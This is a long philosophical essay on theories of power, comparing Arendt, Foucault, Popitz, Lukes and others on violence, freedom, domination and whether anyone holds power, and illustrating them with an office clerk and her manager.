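Hannah Arendt went much further than Foucault in separating power from violence. In her article *Reflections on Violence*, she complained that political scientists used "power", "strength", "force", "authority" and "violence" as though they meant the same thing. She expanded the article into a short book, *On violence* (Arendt, 1969), which came out of the arguments of the late 1960s, when many student radicals were praising violence. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* (Bernstein, 2011) explains that she was attacking a view shared by writers of the left and the right, that violence was simply the most flagrant form of power. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, for example, had written that "the ultimate power is violence". This view makes sense if power means that one person rules another, so Arendt rejected the idea of power as rule.

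Hannah Arendt defines power as the ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Strength, in her terms, belongs to an individual person or thing. Authority is unquestioning recognition, such as a child may give a parent. Violence needs implements, which multiply the strength of whoever uses them.

By Arendt's definitions, the manager who carries the clerk shows strength, because he uses no implement. The manager who locks the door does use one, which brings him closer to violence. Nothing a manager does to her by himself is power. The best example of power in Arendt's sense would be the whole office walking out together at five. Arendt describes a kind of "power to" and Foucault describes "power over", so they are describing different things.

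Arendt also held that power and violence are opposites, and that where one rules absolutely, the other is absent. A gun can produce instant obedience, but "what never can grow out of it is power". Menge finds two main reasons for this view in Arendt's work. People create power by talking, promising and agreeing on rules, whereas violence works without speech and can only interrupt these activities. Violence is also a means to an end, so people who rely on it tend to stop discussing which ends are worth having and discuss only what will work.

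Arendt was not a pacifist. In the 1940s she had called for a Jewish army to fight Hitler, and she admitted that power and violence usually appear together. Bernstein defends her distinction between the two by pointing to the invasion of Iraq. Armies can remove a dictator, but removing him does not automatically produce citizens who debate and decide things as equals.

Bernstein's example is good, but it shows only that violence is not enough to create power. Arendt needs the stronger conclusion that violence contributes nothing to it. Menge points out that she moves from the first claim to the second. She observes that in a concentration camp, where violence rules absolutely, everyone falls silent, and she infers that violence is marginal in politics. That doesn't follow, because most violence does not rule absolutely. She also argues that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and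 informers whose support he cannot get by violence alone. This shows that organised violence depends on power, but power might also depend on violence.

### Whether Foucault agreed with Arendt

The philosopher Johanna Oksala compares Foucault with Arendt in *Violence and the Biopolitics of Modernity* (Oksala, 2010) and finds that both regard the merging of politics with biological life as the key problem of modernity. In her 2012 book *Foucault, Politics, and Violence*, she suggests that Foucault follows Arendt in opposing power to violence. Menge thinks this overlooks a profound difference. Both writers distinguish the two concepts, but Foucault says in the passage where he does so that power often uses violence, while Arendt says that violence can never create power.

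Menge is right about the text, but he and Oksala disagree less than it seems, as he partly concedes in a note. Oksala does not adopt Arendt's view, and her main opponents are theorists who think politics is violent by nature. In *Foucault's Freedom*, an interview with 3:16 AM, she explains that this matters to her because, if violence can never be removed from politics, we can only discuss how to channel it and when to permit it, and radical criticism of violence becomes pointless. Foucault's denial that violence is the hidden nature of power helps her oppose this view, and Menge does not dispute it.

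They also need to agree on what violence is. Oksala limits it to "intentional bodily harm", according to the review of her book *Foucault, Politics, and Violence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One of her reasons, Maze reports, is that a wider definition makes it easy to condemn protests and damage to property as violent. But the manager could carry the clerk back to her desk without harming her, and Foucault's description of violence would still cover it.

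Maze prefers a wider definition, in which violence is anything, physical or not, that prevents people from acting otherwise. This covers the carrying, and also the lock insofar as it prevents leaving. The definition is probably too wide, because a firm that cancels the clerk's login prevents her from working at home, and it would be odd to call that violence.

### Walls, baboons and public torture

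Menge proposes that violence and power are different descriptions, and that both can apply to the same event. People who talk about violence are usually describing physical effects on bodies and things, while people who talk about power are describing effects on what others do or might do. A blow, for example, has physical effects, and it may also affect what the victim and bystanders do later.

He then argues that material things are part of power itself, not only the conditions in which it appears. Power implies some stability, so a person who gets his way once by luck, like an armed robber whom nobody happens to interrupt, does not have much of it. Other people have to go along with him reliably. When the clerk's manager threatens to dismiss her, he is counting on the payroll office to stop her wages and the guard to refuse her card.

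The sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour explained this reliability by comparing humans with baboons. Baboons have ranks and alliances, but according to Callon and Latour they must work out again at each meeting who is superior and who has to stand aside, using only their bodies and signals. Humans also use walls, contracts and uniforms, which last longer than the meetings that produced them. Whether or not this account is accurate about baboons, it describes offices well. Without locks, rosters or door cards, a manager would have to stand by the exit every evening to check when staff left.

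Menge takes walls as his main example. A wall of the right height and thickness gives the people behind it privacy without their having to negotiate for it each time someone passes. It goes on doing this after its builders have died, sometimes in ways they did not want. It also needs guards, cameras or repairs, so its effect does not come from the bricks alone. Menge makes a similar point about empires. Arendt argued that power hardly depends on material means, since a small, well-organised group can rule a vast territory. Menge replies with the historian John Law's account of fifteenth-century Portugal, whose expansion relied on suitable ships, navigational instruments and men trained to use them. Without these, the Portuguese could not have sent orders halfway round the world.

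Most walls injure nobody, so to discuss violence Menge turns to the public tortures at the start of *Discipline and Punish*. Foucault argued that a crime injured the sovereign, and that the execution restored his position through a spectacular display of it. Menge explains how this works using Elaine Scarry's writing on what torture does to language. Extreme pain prevents the victim from speaking for himself, so the torturers can present his cries or his confession as submission, which makes their greater physical strength look like power. Scarry calls the result a "fiction of power". Menge adds that the fiction can come true if the crowd accepts it. People who watch and do not object have begun to cooperate with the authorities, and each of them has seen the others do the same.

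Spectators do not always accept a public display of force. Foucault described executions in eighteenth-century France at which spectators felt pity or outrage, and some that ended in revolt. Photographs of lynchings in the United States in the early twentieth century gave many white viewers a sense of racial dominance, but campaigners later used pictures of racist violence to argue for civil rights laws.

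The crowd is responding to this particular spectacle of pain and apparent submission, and would not have responded in the same way to a proclamation. So it seems too simple to reply, as a defender of Arendt could, that the crowd's cooperation creates the power and the torture only provides the occasion. Menge's comparison with walls is weaker, because an execution, unlike a wall, is soon over and lasts only in memory or photographs. His evidence also fits Foucault's definition rather well, because the torturers act on the possible actions of everybody in the square by acting on the victim's body.

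### Popitz and the power to injure

All of these writers keep violence out of the definition of power. Popitz put it at the beginning. His book *Phänomene der Macht* came out in 1986, and an English translation, *Phenomena of Power*, followed in 2017. Potsch (2025), in *Verletzungsoffen und verletzungsmächtig*, a title that means roughly "open to injury and able to injure", describes how he traced power to four facts about human beings:

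- They can injure one another.
- They worry about the future, so others can make them afraid or hopeful.
- They need standards to live by, and others can set them.
- They depend on artefacts that other people make.

Each of these corresponds to a form of power. Power of action is the ability to harm someone's body, property or place in society by an act directed against him, although Popitz was most interested in bodily harm. Instrumental power uses threats and promises, and authoritative power uses people's wish for recognition. Power through artefacts uses things that people have made or altered. In the clerk's office, the carrying comes closest to power of action. The threat and the docked pay are instrumental, and the remark about good colleagues is authoritative. The locked door, which was hard to classify using Foucault's distinction, is a plain case of power through artefacts.

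Popitz had good reasons for starting with injury. Animals fight over territory in fairly fixed circumstances, but a person can attack anyone at any time, without being angry. He wrote that people never have to be violent but always can be. Every society must therefore use violence to protect its members from one another, and somebody must then limit that violence. He called this a vicious circle and saw no way out of it, though he thought equality before the law, the separation of powers and regular elections could limit the violence of the state. On this account, Oksala's hope of a politics without violence seems remote.

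His account also explains why threats work, which Foucault passes over. Harrington, in *Heinrich Popitz, 'Phenomena of Power'*, explains that threats are easy to sustain when most people already comply, because few penalties have to be carried out. If nearly every clerk stays until seven, the manager can threaten dismissal and rarely have to dismiss anyone. If half the office leaves at five, he has to sack half the office or stop being believed. A promised bonus works the other way round, because the more clerks stay, the more he has to pay. But a threat depends on a real or apparent ability to do harm, and it seems perverse to say that this ability has nothing to do with power.

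Foucault could answer that the ability to injure someone is power over her while she is deciding how to respond, but stops being power over her at the moment of injury. Popitz came close to granting this when he noted that someone who can kill still can't deter people who are ready to die.

The answer doesn't account for injuries that limit what someone can do afterwards. Suppose the manager breaks the clerk's leg, and for six weeks she can't manage the stairs without his help. Foucault counts docking her pay as power because it changes how hard it is for her to leave, and the injury changes that far more. If to govern is "to structure the possible field of action of others", the manager has structured hers by breaking her leg. The philosopher Seth Lazar accordingly counts breaking someone's arm as an exercise of power, and Foucault's definition gives no good reason to disagree. At most,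 Foucault can say that the blow itself is violence and the six weeks of dependence are power. This is Menge's position, that one event can be both, and it means that Foucault's distinction does not sort events into separate groups.

### Clear cases and degrees

The distinction is still useful when applied to a particular person and a particular result. If the manager puts a sedative in the clerk's tea and she is asleep at her desk at half past six, he has been gentle and caused her no pain, but she did not choose to stay. This is violence under Foucault's description, though it may not be under Oksala's definition. If he instead tells her truthfully that the last person who left early lost his job, he may frighten her badly, but he is using power rather than violence. Neither classification depends on how much force he used or how unpleasant it was.

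A locked door is harder to classify as power or violence. Suppose the manager locks the clerk in her office. If it is on the ground floor and has a large window, she can climb out with some embarrassment, so the lock, like the roster, only makes leaving more difficult. On the first floor she might jump, and a young clerk would be more likely to try it than an old one. On the tenth floor she can only ring for help and wait, for ten minutes if the caretaker is in and for an hour if he is not. She is a little less able to leave on her own in each case, and nothing in Foucault's definition identifies the floor on which the manager stops exercising power and starts using violence.

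## Why power needs people who can act otherwise

The clerk locked in on the tenth floor cannot change where she will be at half past six, so Foucault would say that nobody is exercising power over her on that point. He wrote in *The Subject and Power* that people can exercise power "only over free subjects", and only to the extent that those subjects are free. By "free" he means only that they can behave in several ways. They may still be badly informed, afraid or not in charge of their lives.

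Foucault defines power as action upon action, so it requires people who can act otherwise. A manager's threat or deduction can affect a clerk's evening only if she has a choice about what to do. If a lock keeps her in place whatever she does, the lock fully explains where she ends up, and the manager has controlled the position of her body much as he controls the position of his car when he parks it.

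Schubert (2020), in *Freedom as critique*, calls the freedom to act otherwise "analytic freedom", because Foucault derives it from the meaning of "power" and not from evidence about people. No example can therefore refute the claim that power requires this freedom. A critic can only show that Foucault's definition of power classifies cases badly.

### The man in chains

Foucault's own example is slavery, which "is not a power relationship when man is in chains" but what he calls a physical relationship of constraint. Slave owners still had power over their slaves. A chain, like the lock on the office door, controls only where a man is, so an owner who wants him to cut cane has to free his arms and then threaten him, watch him or promise him something. That is power in Foucault's sense, because the man can still work slowly, break the tools or wait for a chance to run.

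In everyday use, people are free when nobody interferes with them, so more power means less freedom. Patton (1989) points out in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom* that Foucault is talking about the actions that must remain open to people when power is exercised. If a clerk is threatened with dismissal for going home at five, she is less free in the everyday sense because she can no longer go home then and keep her job. She is still free in Foucault's sense because she can go home anyway.

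Foucault expected power and freedom to keep provoking each other, and he called this lasting contest an "agonism". The standard English translation makes the passage confusing because he seems to reject talk of "an essential freedom" soon after basing his definition of power on freedom. Schubert notes that the French has *antagonisme* here, so Foucault was rejecting the idea of two enemies in a standoff.

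### Games, government and domination

In an interview on 20 January 1984, five months before he died, Foucault said he was not sure he had used the right words when he first became interested in power (published in English in *Ethics*; Foucault, 1997). He now thought that what people ordinarily call power was often domination, and he distinguished three levels.

*Strategic games* are relations in which people try to direct one another's conduct and each can respond. Foucault's example was the interview he was giving, in which the young interviewer may at first be intimidated by Foucault's age, but Foucault may later become intimidated by the interviewer's youth. Two clerks haggling over the late shift are in a similar position, since either may prevail next week.

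In a *state of domination*, one side has used economic, political or military means to fix a power relation in place, so that the other side can no longer reverse it. Suppose the clerk lives in a town with one employer, rents her flat from the firm and owes it three months' rent. She can still argue with the manager, but she has nothing to bargain with.

*Techniques of government* lie between games and domination. They include rosters, appraisals, deductions and the ways people run a household. Foucault thought them worth studying because people often use them to establish and maintain domination. A firm that lends its clerks rent money and deducts it from their wages has gone some way towards domination, perhaps without planning to.

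A person in a state of domination can still have real options. Foucault discussed marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a wife could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex. He thought these options were only tricks, because they never reversed the husband's domination. The clerk in the one-employer town can likewise take pens home and work slowly on the invoices.

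Foucault said that even when one side seems to have "total power" over the other, it can exercise power only while the other can still kill himself or his opponent. If one person became a thing on which the other could inflict limitless violence, there would be no power relation between them.

It is grim to call the ability to kill oneself freedom, but the example fits Foucault's argument in some cases. A slave owner who wants labour loses it if the slave dies, so he has to take that possibility into account. The example does not fit when the stronger party does not care whether the weaker one lives. A camp guard with orders to kill every prisoner loses nothing when one of them kills herself. By Foucault's own argument, her ability to do so should not count as freedom in relation to that guard, though her ability to attack him might.

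### States and effects of domination

Foucault left it unclear whether domination is a kind of power or something outside it. The man in chains seems to suffer domination without power, since he has no means of escape. The wife had several means of resistance, so she seems to be dominated within a power relation. In *A minimum of domination*, Freyenhagen (2026) finds the evidence inconclusive and thinks it most coherent to place all these relations on a continuum. The continuum has two dimensions: how far someone can resist or act otherwise, and how far the parties can change places.

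People can be free to leave or challenge a relationship without being able to change roles within it. Freyenhagen observes that spouses can now leave a marriage much more easily than they could in the nineteenth century, but the roles of husband and wife are still fairly fixed. Similarly, a university student can contest a mark, make a complaint or evaluate the professor's teaching, but she is unlikely to swap roles with the professor and grade the professor's work.

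The continuum works well for most cases but not at its extreme. Foucault says that no power relation exists where a person has no freedom at all, so the continuum excludes the most complete domination. It is simpler to say that domination gets worse as the person's freedom shrinks, and that it becomes physical constraint when no freedom is left.

Freyenhagen also offers a new reading of "effects of domination", a phrase Foucault used several times without explaining. In a state of domination, the weaker party's beliefs hardly matter, because a chain holds a man whether or not he expects it to. Freyenhagen suggests that effects of domination arise when people believe a relation is more fixed than it is, and so help to make it more fixed. Suppose all the clerks believe that nobody ever gets the roster changed. None of them asks, so nobody gets it changed, and their belief seems better founded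 each year.

Foucault's usage does not always fit this reading. In the 1984 interview, he speaks of domination effects when a teacher subjects a child to "arbitrary and unnecessary authority". The child may see that the authority is arbitrary and still have to stay in the classroom. Freyenhagen claims only that his reading fits many of the passages, and the distinction is useful whether or not Foucault drew it consistently.

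### How little freedom is enough

If being able to jump out of a window counts as freedom, almost everyone is free almost all the time. The requirement that people be free then excludes few people except those who are unconscious, tied up or being carried, so it can't be used to tell which workplaces or governments leave people free.

Foucault could accept this. He needs the requirement that people can act otherwise only to separate power from physical determination, and a low threshold is enough for that. The difference between a clerk who can change jobs and one who cannot is a matter of domination, which he treats separately.

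Ayala (2026), in *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, reports a more serious complaint from Éric Alliez and Maurizio Lazzarato. They argue that because Foucault finds power only where there is freedom, his analysis leaves out colonisation and gender domination, where people have very little freedom.

This seems mistaken as an objection to the definition, because people with very little freedom still have some. Foucault also discussed both kinds of case in the interview. He called a colonised people's attempt to free itself liberation in the strict sense, and he used marriage to illustrate domination. He agreed that people sometimes need liberation before they can practise freedom.

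The complaint is stronger as a criticism of what Foucault chose to emphasise. He brought up colonised peoples mainly to say that getting rid of the coloniser does not settle how they will live afterwards. That is true, but it is not the most important point about colonial rule. His vocabulary of games and strategies also suits people who are able to respond. And since a massacre counts as violence rather than power in his sense, a historian who studied only power relations would miss much of how colonial rulers came to govern. Foucault did accept that violence can be an instrument of power, so the historian may include it, but he offers little help in explaining it.

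### Free subjects whom power has formed

In the first half of *The Subject and Power*, Foucault says that power makes individuals into subjects, and in the second half he says that it acts on subjects who are free. Villadsen (2024), in *'The Subject and Power' – Four Decades Later*, finds a different idea of the subject in each half. The person in the first half acquires an identity from authorities who guide her conscience, and then examines herself by their standards. The person in the second half is "flat" and makes her own choices in surroundings that other people alter.

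We can easily see how a clerk can be free when somebody docks her pay, but it is less clear what her freedom consists of if the manager's remark about good colleagues has taught her what to want.

The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a related difficulty in his 1984 article "Foucault on Freedom and Truth". In Patton's account, Taylor held that power requires somebody or something to impose a constraint on a person who has desires and purposes of her own. The desires must also matter. Keeping someone from her favourite soap powder does not limit her freedom in the way that keeping her from her family does. If power is an imposition of this kind, removing it is liberation, so Taylor thought it incoherent of Foucault to talk about power while discrediting the idea of liberation from it.

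Patton replies that Taylor uses "power" and "domination" interchangeably, and that power in Foucault's sense need not frustrate people's existing desires and may help form new ones. Such power requires a being that can respond in more than one way, but not a true self waiting to be freed. A person in Taylor's sense must do much more, judging her own motives and taking responsibility for what she does. Even the drill in *Discipline and Punish* needs a body that already has some strength and aptitude.

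Patton also describes how the identities available in a society limit what people can do. He draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that new classifications bring new kinds of people into existence. Hacking dates multiple personalities, for example, to about 1875. People can take up some identities freely, such as café waiter or member of a religious sect, while authorities impose others, such as "juvenile in moral danger". Someone whose identity changes becomes a different kind of person, with different actions open to her, rather than escaping power and recovering an inner self. Patton prefers to call this change empowerment.

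Patton's reply shows that Foucault's account is coherent, but it does not settle how free the clerk is once she believes that good colleagues stay late. She can walk out at five, so she meets the minimal condition. Yet someone might always be able to leave at five and never be able to ask where that belief came from. Foucault said that people do not invent the practices by which they shape themselves, but find them as models that their culture proposes, suggests or imposes.

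Schubert thinks most of Foucault's defenders have answered the wrong question by showing that people can always act differently. The harder problem is that power can make use of this freedom. Employers may want staff who are creative, take responsibility and object to inefficient procedures, so a clerk who rebels against a bad filing system may be doing what the firm wants.

Schubert therefore distinguishes the freedom to act differently from "freedom as critique", which is people's ability to reflect critically on how power has formed them. Such reflection can lead them to change their habits, values or politics. People have to learn and practise this ability, so whether they have it depends on the institutions that form them.

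Schubert adapts an argument from the philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition. A kind dictator may leave everyone alone, but only for as long as he chooses. People need laws that would protect them even if he changed his mind or somebody worse replaced him. Schubert calls freedom protected in this way "modally robust", meaning roughly that people would still have it if things had gone differently in any way they easily could have. A clerk who can question the office rules because she happened to share a flat with a trade unionist has that ability by luck. If schools taught everyone to ask whom a rule benefits, she would probably have it even without that flatmate.

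This improves on saying that resistance is always possible, which is just as true of the clerk in the one-employer town but doesn't help her. But it means that some ways of governing people are good because they make people critical, which Schubert admits is a rather un-Foucauldian turn. It also brings back the original problem, since a school can train its pupils to criticise only the things it disapproves of. He answers that critics must keep checking their own criticism and will never become simply free. That is consistent, but it offers no way to tell whether a particular clerk's scepticism is her own.

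Schubert may also exaggerate how much his view differs from Foucault's. He finds in Foucault a partly anarchist suspicion of all government, but in the 1984 interview Foucault said that keeping domination low takes rules of law and techniques of management as well as work on oneself. Foucault did not explain which laws or techniques would achieve this.

### What is wrong with domination

In *Foucault on Modern Power*, Fraser (1981) asked of Foucault's 1970s work why anyone should resist domination: "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" Foucault had claimed to study power as one might study a war, without asking whether it was legitimate. But an analysis of who is winning gives nobody a reason to join one side.

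Fraser thought part of the trouble was that Foucault called too many things power. His examples included both the rules for which statements count as knowledge and forcing information out of people. No society could do without such rules, so it is reasonable to treat them as neutral, but that does not make coercion neutral. Social theorists in the tradition of Max Weber had distinguished authority, force, violence and domination, and Foucault wrote as though unaware of their work. In her view, he needed criteria for telling acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones.

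She also tried to work out which criteria he was tacitly using. When she asked what was wrong with the society in *Discipline and Punish*, Kant's ideas came to mind, above all that it is wrong to treat people solely as means. But these ideas are closely tied to the liberal tradition of rights and limits. Foucault tended to dismiss that tradition as an instrument of domination, so he was contradicting himself if he relied on Kant's ideas.

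Fraser wrote before the essay and the interview, and Foucault's remarks in the interview answer part of her complaint. He said that power is not evil. He saw nothing wrong with lovers who exercise power over each other in an open game, or with a teacher who knows more than her pupils and tells them what to do. His aim was for people to play these games "with as little domination as possible". Freyenhagen cites this aim against critics who accuse Foucault of relying on hidden values. He argues that Foucault states the aim openly and that, although it is wholly negative, people can act on knowing what to avoid. He also thinks the aim allows exceptions. Someone may have to restrain a rapist, leaving him for a time with no way to resist, because the alternative is worse.

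Freyenhagen rejects the demand that Foucault supply a foundation for this aim, because it assumes a particular view of what philosophers should do. Foucault did not want to tell other people how to live, since a philosopher who does so assumes a position of authority, which is one of the things he wanted to question. This is a fair reason for not writing a treatise on ethics, but a weaker reason for leaving the criterion vague.

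The criterion of reversibility is also vague. If domination is bad because the parties cannot change places, then a mother dominates her baby, and a court dominates the person it gives a final judgment against. Freyenhagen says that parenting need not be wrong, which is surely right, but reversibility does not explain why. Foucault comes closer to an explanation when he describes the bad teacher, because there he objects to authority that is arbitrary and unnecessary, and to professors who abuse it. But we have to say what a teacher's authority is for before we can apply those words.

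People can also be wronged without being in a state of domination. A clerk with good prospects elsewhere can bargain or leave, so she is not dominated, but a manager who falsifies her timesheet still cheats her. Foucault can therefore tell Fraser which relations to resist in the worst cases, but he says much less about why we should resist them.

### Options that nobody considers

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault quotes Joseph Servan, an eighteenth-century penal reformer, who wrote that a stupid despot binds people with iron chains, whereas a true politician binds them more firmly by "the chain of their own ideas", which they believe to be their own work. Foucault thought that Servan overrated ideas and neglected bodily habits, but as Freyenhagen shows, he agreed that such bonds may hold better than iron. Unlike a slave in chains, who knows exactly what is stopping him and can't do anything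 about it, Servan's subject could act otherwise but never thinks of doing so.

A clerk might never ask to finish earlier because she has thought about it and likes the late shift. She might not know the firm allows changes. Or she might have read about them in the staff handbook but never thought of asking.

In each case she is free in Foucault's sense, because nothing would stop her from asking. Foucault's requirement that people be free therefore does not exclude influence they fail to notice. If the manager set the default and counted on her not to think about it, he is governing her. The requirement would exclude only influence that bypassed her choice altogether, as some writers claim algorithms do.

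Foucault's requirement that people be able to act otherwise does not show that they can resist in practice. He held that every power relation leaves some possibility of resistance, but people can hardly set out to resist something they have not noticed. Freyenhagen therefore regards power that people cannot see as particularly dangerous.

Foucault described criticism partly as showing people that they have other reasonable options and teaching them what they do not know about their own situation. This suggests a rough way to tell an effect of domination from a state of it. Suppose a colleague tells the clerk that two people on the floor below have had their hours changed. If she asks for the same change and gets it, she had been staying late only because she had not thought to ask. If she says that she could never let the others down, it is hard to know whether she has weighed the matter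 or is repeating what the manager told her. If she asks, the manager refuses, and there is no other job within thirty miles, she was already in a state of domination but did not know it.

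## Whether anyone holds power

For most of a decade, Foucault held that power is not a thing, that nobody possesses it, and that it exists only when someone exercises it. Most people, however, would say that a manager has power over a clerk even on a Sunday, when the office is shut. Foucault tended to run his three claims together, but they are separate. For example, a reputation is not a thing, yet people have reputations and keep them even while asleep.

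### Three denials in three texts

In the 1973 lecture on the imaginary asylum, Foucault first describes the doctor's authority as "endowed with unlimited power". A page later he says that in the asylum, as everywhere else, "power is never something that someone possesses", and that even a group does not possess it. It can function only because there are relays, networks, mutual supports and differences between people. He presumably meant that a doctor with lively eyes and a strong voice could achieve nothing without attendants, locked doors and families willing to send him patients.

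In *Method*, a chapter of the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault denies that power is a substance. He recommends nominalism, the view that a general word need not name any single thing. He writes that "power" is the name people give to "a complex strategical situation in a particular society". It is not an institution, a structure or a strength that some people are born with. In the 1982 essay he says more bluntly that something called Power, with or without a capital letter, does not exist.

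In the 1976 chapter, Foucault again denies that anyone possesses power. He says people do not acquire, seize or share it, and cannot hold on to it or let it slip away. He therefore advises against asking who has power over sexuality and who lacks it. His example is nineteenth-century worry about children's sexual habits. Doctors at first advised parents to watch their children, but psychiatrists dealing with the child eventually began to question the adults' own sexuality. Anyone who had listed the parents as having power at the start would have had to revise the list by the end.

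Foucault plainly makes the remaining claim, that "power exists only when it is put into action", only in the 1982 essay. In 1973 he said that power needs a system of differences before it can start to function, and in 1976 he said that people exercise it from innumerable points. Neither remark implies that power stops existing when nobody is using it.

### A rule that nobody designed

In the 1976 chapter, Foucault calls power relations "both intentional and nonsubjective". He means that people always exercise power with some aim, but no individual's decision produces the overall pattern, and he advises against looking for a "headquarters that presides over" the rationality of power.

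Suppose that nobody in a company's accounts department may leave before seven. The sales director promised customers same-day replies to beat a rival. The finance director wanted each day's invoices sent before midnight. The insurer asked for two people in the building until the alarm is on, and the security firm sets the alarm at seven because that is its cheapest slot. Any of these people would gladly explain their reasons. A personnel officer then wrote "accounts: nine to seven" in the handbook. She believed she was recording a decision, but nobody had made one, so nobody can tell a clerk in the department who decided the hours.

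Foucault says that people are often quite open about their aims at the local level, which he calls "the local cynicism of power". Their tactics then connect, support one another and end up forming a system that no one planned. An economist would accept this much, since prices result from many people's plans in the same way.

But Foucault adds that the aims of the whole system are "decipherable" even when nobody invented it, and it is odd to speak of an aim that no one has. One possible explanation is that arrangements last when they suit the people who could change them. If the late finish had annoyed the directors, one of them would soon have changed the alarm contract. It annoys only the clerks, so it stays, and it works much as if somebody had designed it to benefit the firm. But this explanation depends on particular people who could change the rule and leave it alone.

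The political theorist Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, discusses a similar case, in which many people of ordinary means in large cities cannot find decent housing they can afford. Lukes calls the problem structural to the extent that it is the unplanned result of renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners each acting for their own reasons. Where identifiable people could remedy it and do not, he counts them as powerful because they are responsible. By this test, a director who could renegotiate the alarm contract has power over the clerk's evenings, although he has never thought about them.

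By 1982 Foucault had moved some way in this direction, when he spoke of mechanisms of power only where "certain persons exercise power over others". This is consistent with his earlier remark, since the sales director and the finance director each act on what the clerk can do, but neither is responsible for the whole rule. It does change his advice to researchers, because in 1976 he had told them not to look for who has the power.

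Judith Butler found a related puzzle in *Discipline and Punish*, where Foucault says that power is a strategy no subject owns. In *Bodies and power, revisited*, Butler asks who "they" are when Foucault writes about those who struggle against power. The word seems to refer first to people who lack power and then to power relations themselves. Critics complain that he turns power into a person and people into its effects. Butler thinks this conclusion is hasty, and reads the ambiguity as an attempt to break the habit of picturing a subject who either has power or lacks it. Butler may be right, but the 1982 wording is more useful to the clerk, who needs to know whom to ask.

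### Power as a disposition

The philosopher Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, holds that power is a disposition, a property that something can have without showing it. A glass is fragile before it breaks, and a judge who passes no sentence today still has the power to pass one.

On this view, people commonly make two mistakes about power. The *exercise fallacy* equates a power with its use, and the *vehicle fallacy* equates it with the resources behind it. Lukes explains both by drawing on the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who found the first in David Hume, who called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous, and the second in René Descartes, who tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties.

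Political scientists had a defensible reason for committing the exercise fallacy. C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a few people held the commanding positions in American business, government and the armed forces, and that this mattered more than whether they made any particular decision. Dahl replied in 1958 that Mills had not tested his claim. To show that an elite rules, Dahl argued, one must find important decisions on which it disagrees with other groups and see whether it regularly wins.

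It is fair to ask for evidence of a power, but that evidence is not the power itself. Stirring some sugar into water shows that sugar dissolves, and the sugar left in the jar is just as soluble. Lukes likewise treats success in decisions as evidence of power, and resources as a clue to who has it. He counts himself among those who have confused the two. In 1974 he defined power by what happens when A *exercises* it over B against B's interests, which he later called a mistake.

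The vehicle fallacy, which treats resources as power, is tempting because resources are easy to count. Lukes's counterexamples are Vietnam and Iraq after the 2003 invasion, where the United States had military superiority without comparable power. One could reply that a resource is a good measure of power if we compare it with what everybody else has, since a thousand pounds buys more influence in a poor village than in a rich one. But this reply takes account of how other people will respond to the money, so it no longer treats the money alone as the power.

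Morriss's case rests partly on what people need the word for. According to Lukes, he describes three uses:

- In practical life, we want to know who could help or harm us. The political theorist Brian Barry remarked that the powerful in any society must include the people whom the CIA would want to bribe.
- In moral argument, someone accused of failing to prevent a disaster may have an excuse if he could not have prevented it.
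- In judging a society, we ask how far its members can meet their own needs and how far they are subject to other people's power.

All of these concern what people *could* do. The CIA pays an official for something he has not done yet, so a record of his past use of power is useful only as a guide to what he could do.

A person with a power can usually decline to use it, whereas fire must burn dry wood when it meets it. Kenny calls a power that a person can decline to use a two-way power. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines people as having power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. A judge, for example, may use the same power to free a defendant or to send him to prison.

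John Stuart Mill's marriage is a good test of whether power exists only when it is used. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, recalls that Victorian law gave Mill a power over his wife that he thought unjust. He could refuse to use it, but only a change in the law would have freed her from it. If power existed only in use, his refusal would have been enough to end it.

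Abizadeh goes further and argues that people can benefit from their power without doing anything. For example, a mafia godfather's henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out without being told. Barry and the political scientist Keith Dowding would call such a person lucky rather than powerful. Abizadeh answers that any gangster who has to plead, cajole and bribe would envy the godfather's power. This is convincing as long as the henchmen act because of his wishes, but if they would have done the same thing whatever he wanted, he does look merely lucky.

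### Lukes's case against Foucault

Lukes admires much of the research that Foucault inspired but thinks that Foucault exaggerated. In his view, Foucault's books of the 1970s give the impression that power makes people what they are and that nobody can escape it. Lukes objects that Foucault described how certain institutions were *meant* to work and did not compare prisons to see which produced obedient prisoners. In Foucault's later work, Lukes argues, the idea is reduced to the sociological commonplace that people grow up into roles their culture offers them and sometimes reject those roles.

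This criticism is fair to the books, though less so to the 1982 essay, which leaves room for people to respond unexpectedly. It also affects the question of who holds power. Someone who studies only a prison's design learns what the governor was supposed to be able to do, but not whether he can do it, which depends on the guards and the prisoners.

Lukes also attributes power only to agents, not to structures, relations or processes. On this he disagrees with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward, who used Foucault's ideas in a study of two schools in Connecticut. North End served a poor, largely black urban neighbourhood, and its teachers insisted on obedience, partly to protect the children from the dangers of the street. Fair View served a white, upper-middle-class suburb, and its pupils helped to make the rules and argued with the staff. Hayward defined power as a network of boundaries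 that limits what anybody can do. She found these limits as firm at Fair View as at North End, and denied that Fair View's teachers were powerful.

Lukes replies that Fair View's norms encouraged children to criticise rules and confront authority, so Hayward overlooks the freedom that their social position gave them. He seems right, though unwritten standards may well have limited what Fair View's teachers and pupils could imagine doing. Pupils there could help to change rules they disliked, whereas North End pupils could expect punishment for breaking rules.

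Another study that Lukes cites suggests that researchers can use Foucault's ideas and still say who has power. Bent Flyvbjerg followed a prize-winning plan to improve the centre of Aalborg, in Denmark, including a long dispute over where to put the bus terminal. He described how well-placed people framed the issues and presented the information, while weaker groups gave way or resisted feebly. Most residents ended up worse off. Flyvbjerg used Foucault's ideas about knowledge to explain how the winners won.

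Lukes accepts a drawback of his own approach, which is that if the powerful are those we can hold responsible, people with different moral views will find power in different places. One person may think the director should have noticed what the alarm contract did to the clerks' evenings, while another may think it was none of his business. They will disagree about whether he has power over the clerks, and more facts about the contract may not settle the disagreement.

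### The teacher, the boss and the robber

Calling power a disposition does not explain what it rests on. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together, and one can reasonably ask what underlies the manager's power in the same way. Thomas Wartenberg's example of a teacher suggests that it lies largely in other people, rather than in something about the manager, such as his rank or temper.

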